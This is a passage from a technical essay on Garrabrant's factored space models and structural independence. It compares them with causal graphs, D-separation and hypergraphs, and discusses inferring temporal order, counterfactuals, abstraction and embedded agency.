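Encryption shows that statistical independence does not satisfy composition. If the key is a string of fair random bits and the ciphertext is the XOR of the message and the key, the message is independent of the key and of the ciphertext, but the key and ciphertext together determine the message. Structural independence satisfies composition because the joint history of two variables is the union of their histories, and a set disjoint from each history is disjoint from their union. In the encryption example, if the message and the key are the factors, the message and the ciphertext are not structurally independent.

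*A Theory of Structural Independence* proves that variables which are structurally independent in pairs are also independent as a group. This is useful, but it also means that no factored space model is a perfect map of the encryption example. A perfect map would make the message structurally independent of the key and of the ciphertext separately. By composition and soundness, the message would then be independent of both together, which is false. Causal graphs fail here for the same reason. The framework treats at least one of these independences as accidental, although the designer of the cipher chose fair bits to obtain it.

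### Greater expressive power

*Factored space models* proves that whenever a causal graph is a perfect map of a distribution, some factored space model is too, and that the converse is false. Its formal counterexample has a single factor with the values 0, 1 and 2. One variable is the factor's value, and the other is whether that value is above 0. Since the first determines the second, the second is independent of itself given the first. No graph can express this, because the path of length zero from a node to itself is blocked only by conditioning on that node.

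This is a weak counterexample. *Qualitative Mechanism Independence* (Richardson, Peters and Halpern, 2025) points out that a variable is independent of itself given another exactly when the other determines it, but that the usual axioms for graphs do not count such statements as well formed. If we consider only disjoint sets of variables, as is customary for d-separation, the only fact left to represent is that the two variables are dependent, and a graph with a single arrow between them represents that perfectly.

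This objection does not apply to the mean example, because both independences that rule out a causal graph concern distinct variables. The three-coin factored space is a perfect map of this example. For X1, X2, Y and Z, there are 24 statements of the form "these two variables are independent given this set of the others". If the coins are fair, eight are true, and all eight are structural. The composition axiom extends the match from pairs to larger groups of variables. The framework can therefore represent some distributions that ordinary causal graphs cannot, even by the stricter standard.

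### D-separation and hypergraphs

Causal graphs can also handle derived variables if we change the test for independence. In 1990, Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl introduced D-separation, with a capital D, for graphs in which the modeller marks some nodes as exact functions of their parents. The test is the same as d-separation except that a marked node also counts as known whenever all its parents are known.

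The two papers on factored spaces disagree about how well D-separation handles deterministic nodes. According to *Factored space models*, it does not cover the mean example. *A Theory of Structural Independence* describes it as capturing structural independence in graphs with deterministic nodes, with the functions "in general position". This means the test uses the fact that one variable is a function of others, but not which function it is.

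The definition supports the second account. If Y is marked as a function of the coins and we know the coins, then Y counts as known. Y then blocks the only path between Y and Z, the arrow between them, because on the usual reading the rule applies to the ends of a path as well as its interior. Ordinary d-separation doesn't need to specify this, since the ends are never among the known variables. Y also blocks every path from the coins to Z, so D-separation gives both of the independences that no ordinary causal graph can represent together.

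D-separation does miss another independence in the same example. X2 and Z together determine X1, because each combination of X1 and N gives a different value of Z. Given X2 and Z, X1 and Y are therefore both constant, and so trivially independent. But this independence depends on the exact numbers, and D-separation uses only the graph, where the arrow from X1 to Y is open.

The limitation is clearer in an example with two coins, A and B. Let V = A XOR B and W = A XOR V. The two XORs with A cancel, so W always equals B and is independent of A whatever the coins' biases. The graph has arrows from A and B to V, and from A and V to W. Even with V and W marked as functions, the arrow from A to W remains open, so D-separation does not find the independence. In the factored space, the history of W is {B} and the history of A is {A}. If W were instead 1 only when A and V are both 1, W would depend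 on A but the graph would be identical, so no test that uses only the graph could give the right answer in both cases.

A modeller who noticed that W equals B could redraw the graph. Structural independence accounts for this equality automatically, but it needs the actual functions as input.

Richardson and colleagues take a third approach, replacing the graph with a directed hypergraph. Each arrow can have several sources and targets and represents a mechanism with its own independent noise. Two mechanisms can share a target, which lets the hypergraph express determinism. For example, if two independent mechanisms without inputs both determine X, then X must be constant, because two independent values can always agree only if neither is random. Adding more arrows from X to Y can likewise force Y to be a function of X. The approach also covers causal cycles, which ordinary causal graphs exclude.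 However, like D-separation, the hypergraph records which variables a mechanism uses but not which function it computes, so it does not distinguish the two versions of W.

### Infinite sample spaces

The theorem so far requires a finite sample space, but the energies and temperature of a gas are continuous. *A Theory of Structural Independence* extends it to arbitrary random variables and infinitely many factors. The proof still averages two distributions that differ in one factor, but the extended theorem also needs a fixed distribution, called a reference measure. The theorem covers only distributions that make the background variables independent and give probability zero to every event that has probability zero under the reference measure.

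Each exact value of a continuous variable usually has probability zero, so both histories and probabilities conditional on such a variable are defined only up to exceptions of total probability zero. A finite space avoids this problem because a uniform distribution gives every outcome positive probability and can serve as the reference for all other distributions.

Mayer's counterexample shows that the reference measure is unavoidable. The space has two factors, each made of two copies of the interval from 0 to 1. Mayer constructs a variable Z such that, over part of the space, each value of Z leaves exactly four possible outcomes, one for each combination of copies. These form a rectangle, the product of two values of the first factor and two of the second. In a finite space, this would make the factors independent given Z.

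Under the uniform distribution, they are dependent. A small range of values of Z corresponds to four small regions, one of which is 1 − αβ times the size of each of the other three, where α and β are numbers between 0 and 1 that determine the slant of the regions. If α and β are both 1/4, each factor has probability 32/63 of being in its first copy given Z. Independence would make the probability that both are in their first copies (32/63)², or about 0.258, but it is 16/63, or about 0.254.

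We can also choose one value of Z and put probability 1/4 on each of its four outcomes. The factors are independent under this distribution too, and they remain independent given Z. The history of the first factor given Z therefore contains one factor under this distribution and two under the uniform one. Since the rectangles cover the whole region, no single definition of the history at each outcome can be right for both kinds of distribution.

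Mayer conjectures that a history that assigns sets of factors to events, instead of to individual outcomes, would work for all distributions with independent factors. It also remains unclear how to generalize the theory to processes that evolve in continuous time, because the conditional probabilities at different times cannot vary independently.

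## Causal order, levels of abstraction and embedded agents

The main theorem goes from a factored space to the independences that hold in its distributions. Garrabrant originally aimed to reason in the other direction, from observed independences to the order of the variables. He and his co-authors also hoped to describe a system at several levels of abstraction at once, and to model agents that reason about themselves. The work on inference from data includes proofs, but only for small examples. The work on abstraction and agents consists mostly of definitions and proposals.

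### Inferring order from two variables

Let X and Y be two bits, unrelated to the coins of the earlier examples, with these probabilities:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| X = 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

X and Y are dependent, because Y is 1 with probability 0.2 when X is 0 and 0.8 when X is 1. A causal graph with an arrow from X to Y fits this table, and so does one with the arrow reversed. Independence tests on X and Y alone cannot determine the arrow's direction.

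Garrabrant's method considers every variable that can be defined on the four outcomes, including V = X XOR Y. X and V are independent, since V is 1 with probability 0.2 whether X is 0 (0.14/0.70) or 1 (0.06/0.30). Y and V are dependent, since V is 1 with probability 0.10 when Y is 0 and 0.37 when Y is 1.

Suppose that the independence of X and V is structural, so their histories have no factor in common. Garrabrant's post *Finite Factored Sets: Inferring Time* (2021) shows that the order of X and Y then follows:

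1. Y and V together determine X, so every factor in H(X) is in H(Y) or H(V). None is in H(V), so H(X) is contained in H(Y).
2. X and Y together determine V. By the same reasoning, H(V) is contained in H(Y).
3. V is not constant, so H(V) contains at least one factor. That factor is in H(Y) but not in H(X).

X is therefore strictly before Y in every model that makes X and V structurally independent, however many hidden factors the model has.

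Garrabrant also gives an example with a third bit, Z. Suppose that X and V are each independent of Z given Y, that each depends on Z when nothing is known, and that Y does not fully determine Z. Then X is strictly before Y, and Y is strictly before Z.

A user of causal graphs could reach the same conclusion about X and Y by adding V as a third node. X and V are independent but become dependent given Y, which is the pattern of a collider, so both arrows point into Y. This inference holds even though the three variables are deterministically related. Garrabrant's method removes the need to think of V beforehand. This too has a precedent in earlier work by Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens, cited in *Factored space models*, which infers causes from independences between functions of two binary variables.

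*A Theory of Structural Independence* extends the argument to sums. If V1 is structurally independent of V1 + V2, then H(V1) is contained in H(V2), because the sum and V2 together determine V1. For example, suppose the amounts bank customers withdraw are independent of their opening balances. The opening balance is the sum of the withdrawal and the remaining balance, so the withdrawal comes before the remaining balance. The same proof works for any operation whose result, together with V2, determines V1, including XOR.

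### When an independence is a coincidence

The data show only that X and V are independent under one distribution. The conclusion also requires assuming that this independence is not a coincidence, and in some models it is. For example, the factored space built from the graph Y → X can reproduce the table exactly, but in that model Y is strictly before X, and X and V are independent only because of the particular probabilities.

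Garrabrant's assumption plays the same role as faithfulness does for causal graphs, but in its general form it covers every variable on the sample space rather than only those on a researcher's list. The 4,140 variables on a sample space of eight outcomes give about 35 billion statements of the form "A is independent of B given D". Many are trivial, but a researcher who tested the rest on a finite dataset would find many apparent independences by chance.

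Symmetry makes the argument above fail more systematically. Let X be 1 if a person earns more than the median income, and let Y be 1 if the person is older than the median age. Each variable is 1 with probability 0.5, which is enough to make X XOR Y independent of X and also of Y, however closely income and age are related. The argument would then put X strictly before Y and Y strictly before X, which is impossible. Rohin Shah notes the same exception for fair coins and attributes it to the special status of the probability 0.5.

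Garrabrant conceded in the AXRP interview that his framework, like Pearl's, doesn't "believe in rational probabilities". A reasoner with no grounds for preferring one option to another will often assign probabilities such as 1/2 or 1/4, and these create independences that the structure does not explain. He suggested adding symmetries to the factored space. For instance, if a model has five bits and a rule that any two can be swapped, its distributions would be those in which the bits are independent and have the same bias. He didn't expect the main theorem to carry over unchanged, and he had not worked out how inference would work.

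### Choosing a model and computing the answer

The method takes a list of independences and dependences and reports only the conclusions that hold in every model consistent with the list. It does not select a model. If one model fits, infinitely many do, because one can always add factors that have no effect on the observations. Researchers who use causal graphs usually prefer the simplest graph that fits. Factored space models have no established counterpart to this rule, so someone who wants a prediction where the models differ needs another way to choose among them.

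There is also no efficient algorithm for inference. Mayer's proof that inference is decidable guarantees an answer eventually, but not in a practical amount of time. In 2021, Garrabrant described his examples as proofs of concept and suggested that a computer could search for more arguments of the same kind. *A Theory of Structural Independence* calls the example with sums a toy example and leaves causal discovery to future work.

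Filan asked in the interview how a person could collect the necessary independences from a life that happens only once. Garrabrant replied that inference makes most sense for a trial that one can repeat many times, as with Pearl's method.

### Time, causation and intervention

Even if we correctly infer that X is before Y, X may not cause Y. For example, the table above also fits a barometer reading, X, and a storm, Y. Suppose air pressure is low on 30 percent of days and the barometer always shows this correctly. A storm occurs when pressure is low and not otherwise, except that an independent disturbance reverses the outcome on 20 percent of days. The history of the reading contains only the pressure, while the history of the storm contains both the pressure and the disturbance. The reading is therefore strictly before the storm, even though changing the reading would not affect the storm.

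*A Theory of Structural Independence* avoids this problem by requiring each observed variable to have some noise of its own. Its lemma that containment of histories makes one variable an ancestor of another in a causal model applies only under this condition. The barometer has no noise of its own, and if it did, its history would include that noise and would no longer be contained in the storm's. The condition is reasonable, but it excludes derived variables, which were the reason for replacing causal graphs.

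Garrabrant would probably reject the question. He told Filan that his deepest disagreement with Pearl concerns whether variables are real. In his view a variable is nothing more than its information, so if X′ is a copy of X, it makes no sense to ask which of the two Y responds to. In Pearl's theory, we can answer this by changing one while holding the other fixed and seeing what happens to Y. The pressure and the reading carry the same information, but changing them has different effects, which matters to anyone who wants to prevent storms.

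The word "time" is easier to defend. *Factored space models* points out that if the values of the background variables become known one by one, in any order, a variable that is structurally before another is never determined after it. This is an order in which values are determined, and the barometer example is consistent with it.

The LessWrong writer Dalcy offers a more ambitious defence in *The Metaphysical Structure of Pearl's Theory of Time*. On Dalcy's reading, Pearl's theory defines time as the order of the variables in a perfect map. Its essential ingredients are a mathematical structure, a test that matches the structure's independences to those of the distribution, and an order that agrees with the test. Factored space models have all three, and their order covers every variable on the space instead of only the nodes of a graph. The theory of factored space models is therefore a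 theory of time if Pearl's is.

A commenter in the same discussion traces the approach to Hans Reichenbach's book *The Direction of Time* and objects that independences don't determine an order, since a chain and its reversal imply the same ones. The response to this objection is that colliders still fix the direction of some arrows. Both points are correct, so independences determine part of an order in some cases, which is weaker than a definition of time. A factored space can sometimes determine more of the order through variables such as the XOR. The discussion leaves open whether the correlations in the actual universe suffice to recover its whole causal structure.

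*Factored space models* defines no interventions or counterfactuals, although Mayer's thesis had defined interventions for spaces built from causal graphs. Some changes are still easy to describe in any factored space, because an outcome is a list of independent entries and we can replace one while keeping the others. In the three-coin example, we can ask what Z would have been if the first coin had shown 1.

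It is harder to say what would have happened if the mean of the two coins had been 1/2 instead of 0, because either coin could have been the one to change. Z would be 1/2 plus the third coin in both cases, but there is no definite answer for what the first coin would have been.

Garrabrant turned this distinction into a definition in 2022. An event is counterfactable relative to the variables one cares about if, given that the event occurred, those variables are structurally independent of the factors in its history. A mean of 1/2 is counterfactable relative to Z but not relative to the first coin. Likewise, in the cholesterol example, "suppose total cholesterol were lower" is ambiguous relative to heart disease because the risk depends on which component falls.

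When an event is not counterfactable, Garrabrant proposes replacing it with a more specific, counterfactable event whose history contains no additional factors. Pearl's interventions are one way to do this. In the graph A → B, the event B = 1 can occur because A is 0 and B0 is 1, or because A is 1 and B1 is 1. Intervening to set B to 1 means setting both B0 and B1 to 1, so that B is 1 whatever A is. This does not change the probabilities for A, whereas learning that B is 1 may change them.

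The factored space does not determine which replacement is right. Garrabrant has to start from a causal graph to recover Pearl's interventions, which he presented as an illustration, not as the correct choice. In practice, almost any real event has an enormous history, so an event specific enough to be counterfactable might have to describe most of the past. Garrabrant replied that one can take the shared past as given, use a coarse model of the world, or treat counterfactability as a matter of degree. The last option would need a new definition, because structural independence either holds or fails.

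### One model or several

Causal abstraction, the established way to relate levels of description, gives each level its own causal model. In Beckers and Halpern's version, a function translates each state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse one. The coarse model is a good abstraction if intervening on the detailed model and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding intervention on the coarse model.

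Suppose the detailed model contains the two coins and Z, and the coarse model contains Z and the coins' mean, Y. Setting the coins to (0, 1) or to (1, 0) translates to setting Y to 1/2, and both settings have the same effect on Z, so the mean passes. Total cholesterol fails because it does not determine the risk of heart disease.

A factored space model can include all the variables and express a similar test as a conditional independence. The coins are structurally independent of Z given their mean, so the mean keeps everything in the coins that is relevant to Z. The two components of cholesterol are not independent of heart disease given total cholesterol. Garrabrant suggested in 2021 that this kind of independence is part of what makes a summary good.

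*Factored space models* argues that causal abstraction needs separate models because no causal graph can be a perfect map of variables at both levels. This is plausible, but the paper does not translate causal abstraction into its own terms or show that a single model can do what causal abstraction does. Researchers can use causal abstraction to predict the effects of an intervention, which they cannot do from a conditional independence alone. The paper mentions that Atticus Geiger and colleagues have used causal abstraction to interpret neural networks, and it expresses interest in applying its own ideas to the same problem, but it does not develop this.

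Putting everything in one model also requires the modeller to find independent factors. The energies of gas particles are a natural choice, but they aren't independent if the container is sealed and insulated, because the total energy is then fixed, so the modeller would have to choose other factors.

Garrabrant conceded to Filan that real abstractions are also only approximate, but added that people don't analyse systems in full detail anyway. Two calculators are not exact copies, but it is useful to treat them as if they were in a high-level model. He then said he wasn't sure determinism was the real issue, and that it might be a distraction from his disagreement with Pearl about variables.

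This justifies using exact functions in a simplified model, but it doesn't show how much error the conclusions can tolerate, and structural time can tolerate none. For example, the mean of the two coins is strictly before Z. If someone reports the mean with a tiny random error, that error is in the report's history but not in Z's, so the report is not before Z. The causal abstraction literature includes work on approximate abstractions by Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Halpern, but *Factored space models* has no equivalent.

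### Agents inside the world they model

Garrabrant's main motivation was embedded agency, the study of agents whose thinking is a physical part of the world they reason about. Other agents can predict, copy or alter such an agent, and its predictions help cause what it predicts.

Filan gave the example of a Go player who imagines the result of a move before making the move. If the imagined result is an abstract version of the actual result, we might draw an arrow from the actual result to the imagined one, because the actual result determines its abstract version. The imagined result also influences the move, and the move influences the actual result. These arrows form a loop, which a causal graph cannot contain.

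Garrabrant proposes removing the first arrow. A coarse description is never later than a detailed description of the same thing, so the prediction can come before the choice, and the choice before the full result. For example, a chess player sees two moves that each force checkmate and picks one at random. The position on the board settles the prediction "I will win". The move depends on the position and the random choice. The complete record depends on the position, the random choice and the opponent's replies. The three histories are nested, and there is no loop, even though the prediction is a function of the complete record.

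The example works because the player wins whichever move she picks. If her choice could affect who wins, the winner's history would include the choice, and her prediction could not both be an exact function of the result and come before the move. But an agent usually compares actions because they would lead to different results, and all but one of its predictions are about results that never happen. Nested histories therefore cover correct predictions of what the agent will in fact bring about, while comparing actions requires a theory of counterfactuals.

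Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, involves a second agent. The player can take a closed box alone or together with a box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put a large sum in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. If the predictor is never wrong, Garrabrant treats the prediction and the choice as one variable that affects the world in two places. They are simultaneous in structural time, although the prediction is physically earlier. He thinks abstraction becomes essential when the player can also simulate the predictor. The player's computation then contains a prediction of itself, which has to be coarser than the computation because the computation cannot contain a complete copy of itself.

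Garrabrant also defined what it means for an agent to observe an event, without referring to sensors or beliefs. The agent's choice must be independent of whether the event occurs, and if the event does not occur, the choice must be independent of everything the agent cares about. The agent can then safely act as if the event has occurred. Someone deciding what to do in case of rain meets both conditions if the decision does not affect the weather and has no consequences on dry days. The second condition fails, as Garrabrant intended, when a predictor rewards people on dry days for what they would have done in the rain.

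These definitions are precise, but they are not a theory of how an embedded agent should decide. Shah observed in 2021 that, apart from a few examples of causal inference, nobody had yet done the work on the application that motivated the framework. Since then, the posts that LessWrong lists under *Finite Factored Sets* have mostly explained the mathematics, extended it or related it to causal graphs. They include Mayer's 2025 announcement of *A Theory of Structural Independence*, which applies its theory to causal discovery.

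*Factored space models* returns to agents only in its closing discussion. It suggests, "more speculatively", that the framework may help with systems that refer to themselves, such as language models whose summaries of their own thoughts influence their later thoughts. It also suggests the framework may help describe systems in terms of their goals, or as systems whose actions result from their model of the consequences. It gives no definitions or examples for either idea.

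In the AXRP interview, Garrabrant suggested that a better choice of variables might make a neural network easier to understand. Suppose a symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. We could describe it completely by its number and whether it is "grue" (a green 0 or a blue 1), but this makes two unrelated properties look connected. We can use the two-variable argument to identify number and colour as the more basic pair, provided the probabilities are not special. Garrabrant said individual neurons might be like grue. He did not expect anyone to apply his mathematics to networks directly, and he said he sometimes doubted whether the work on embedded agency would be useful.
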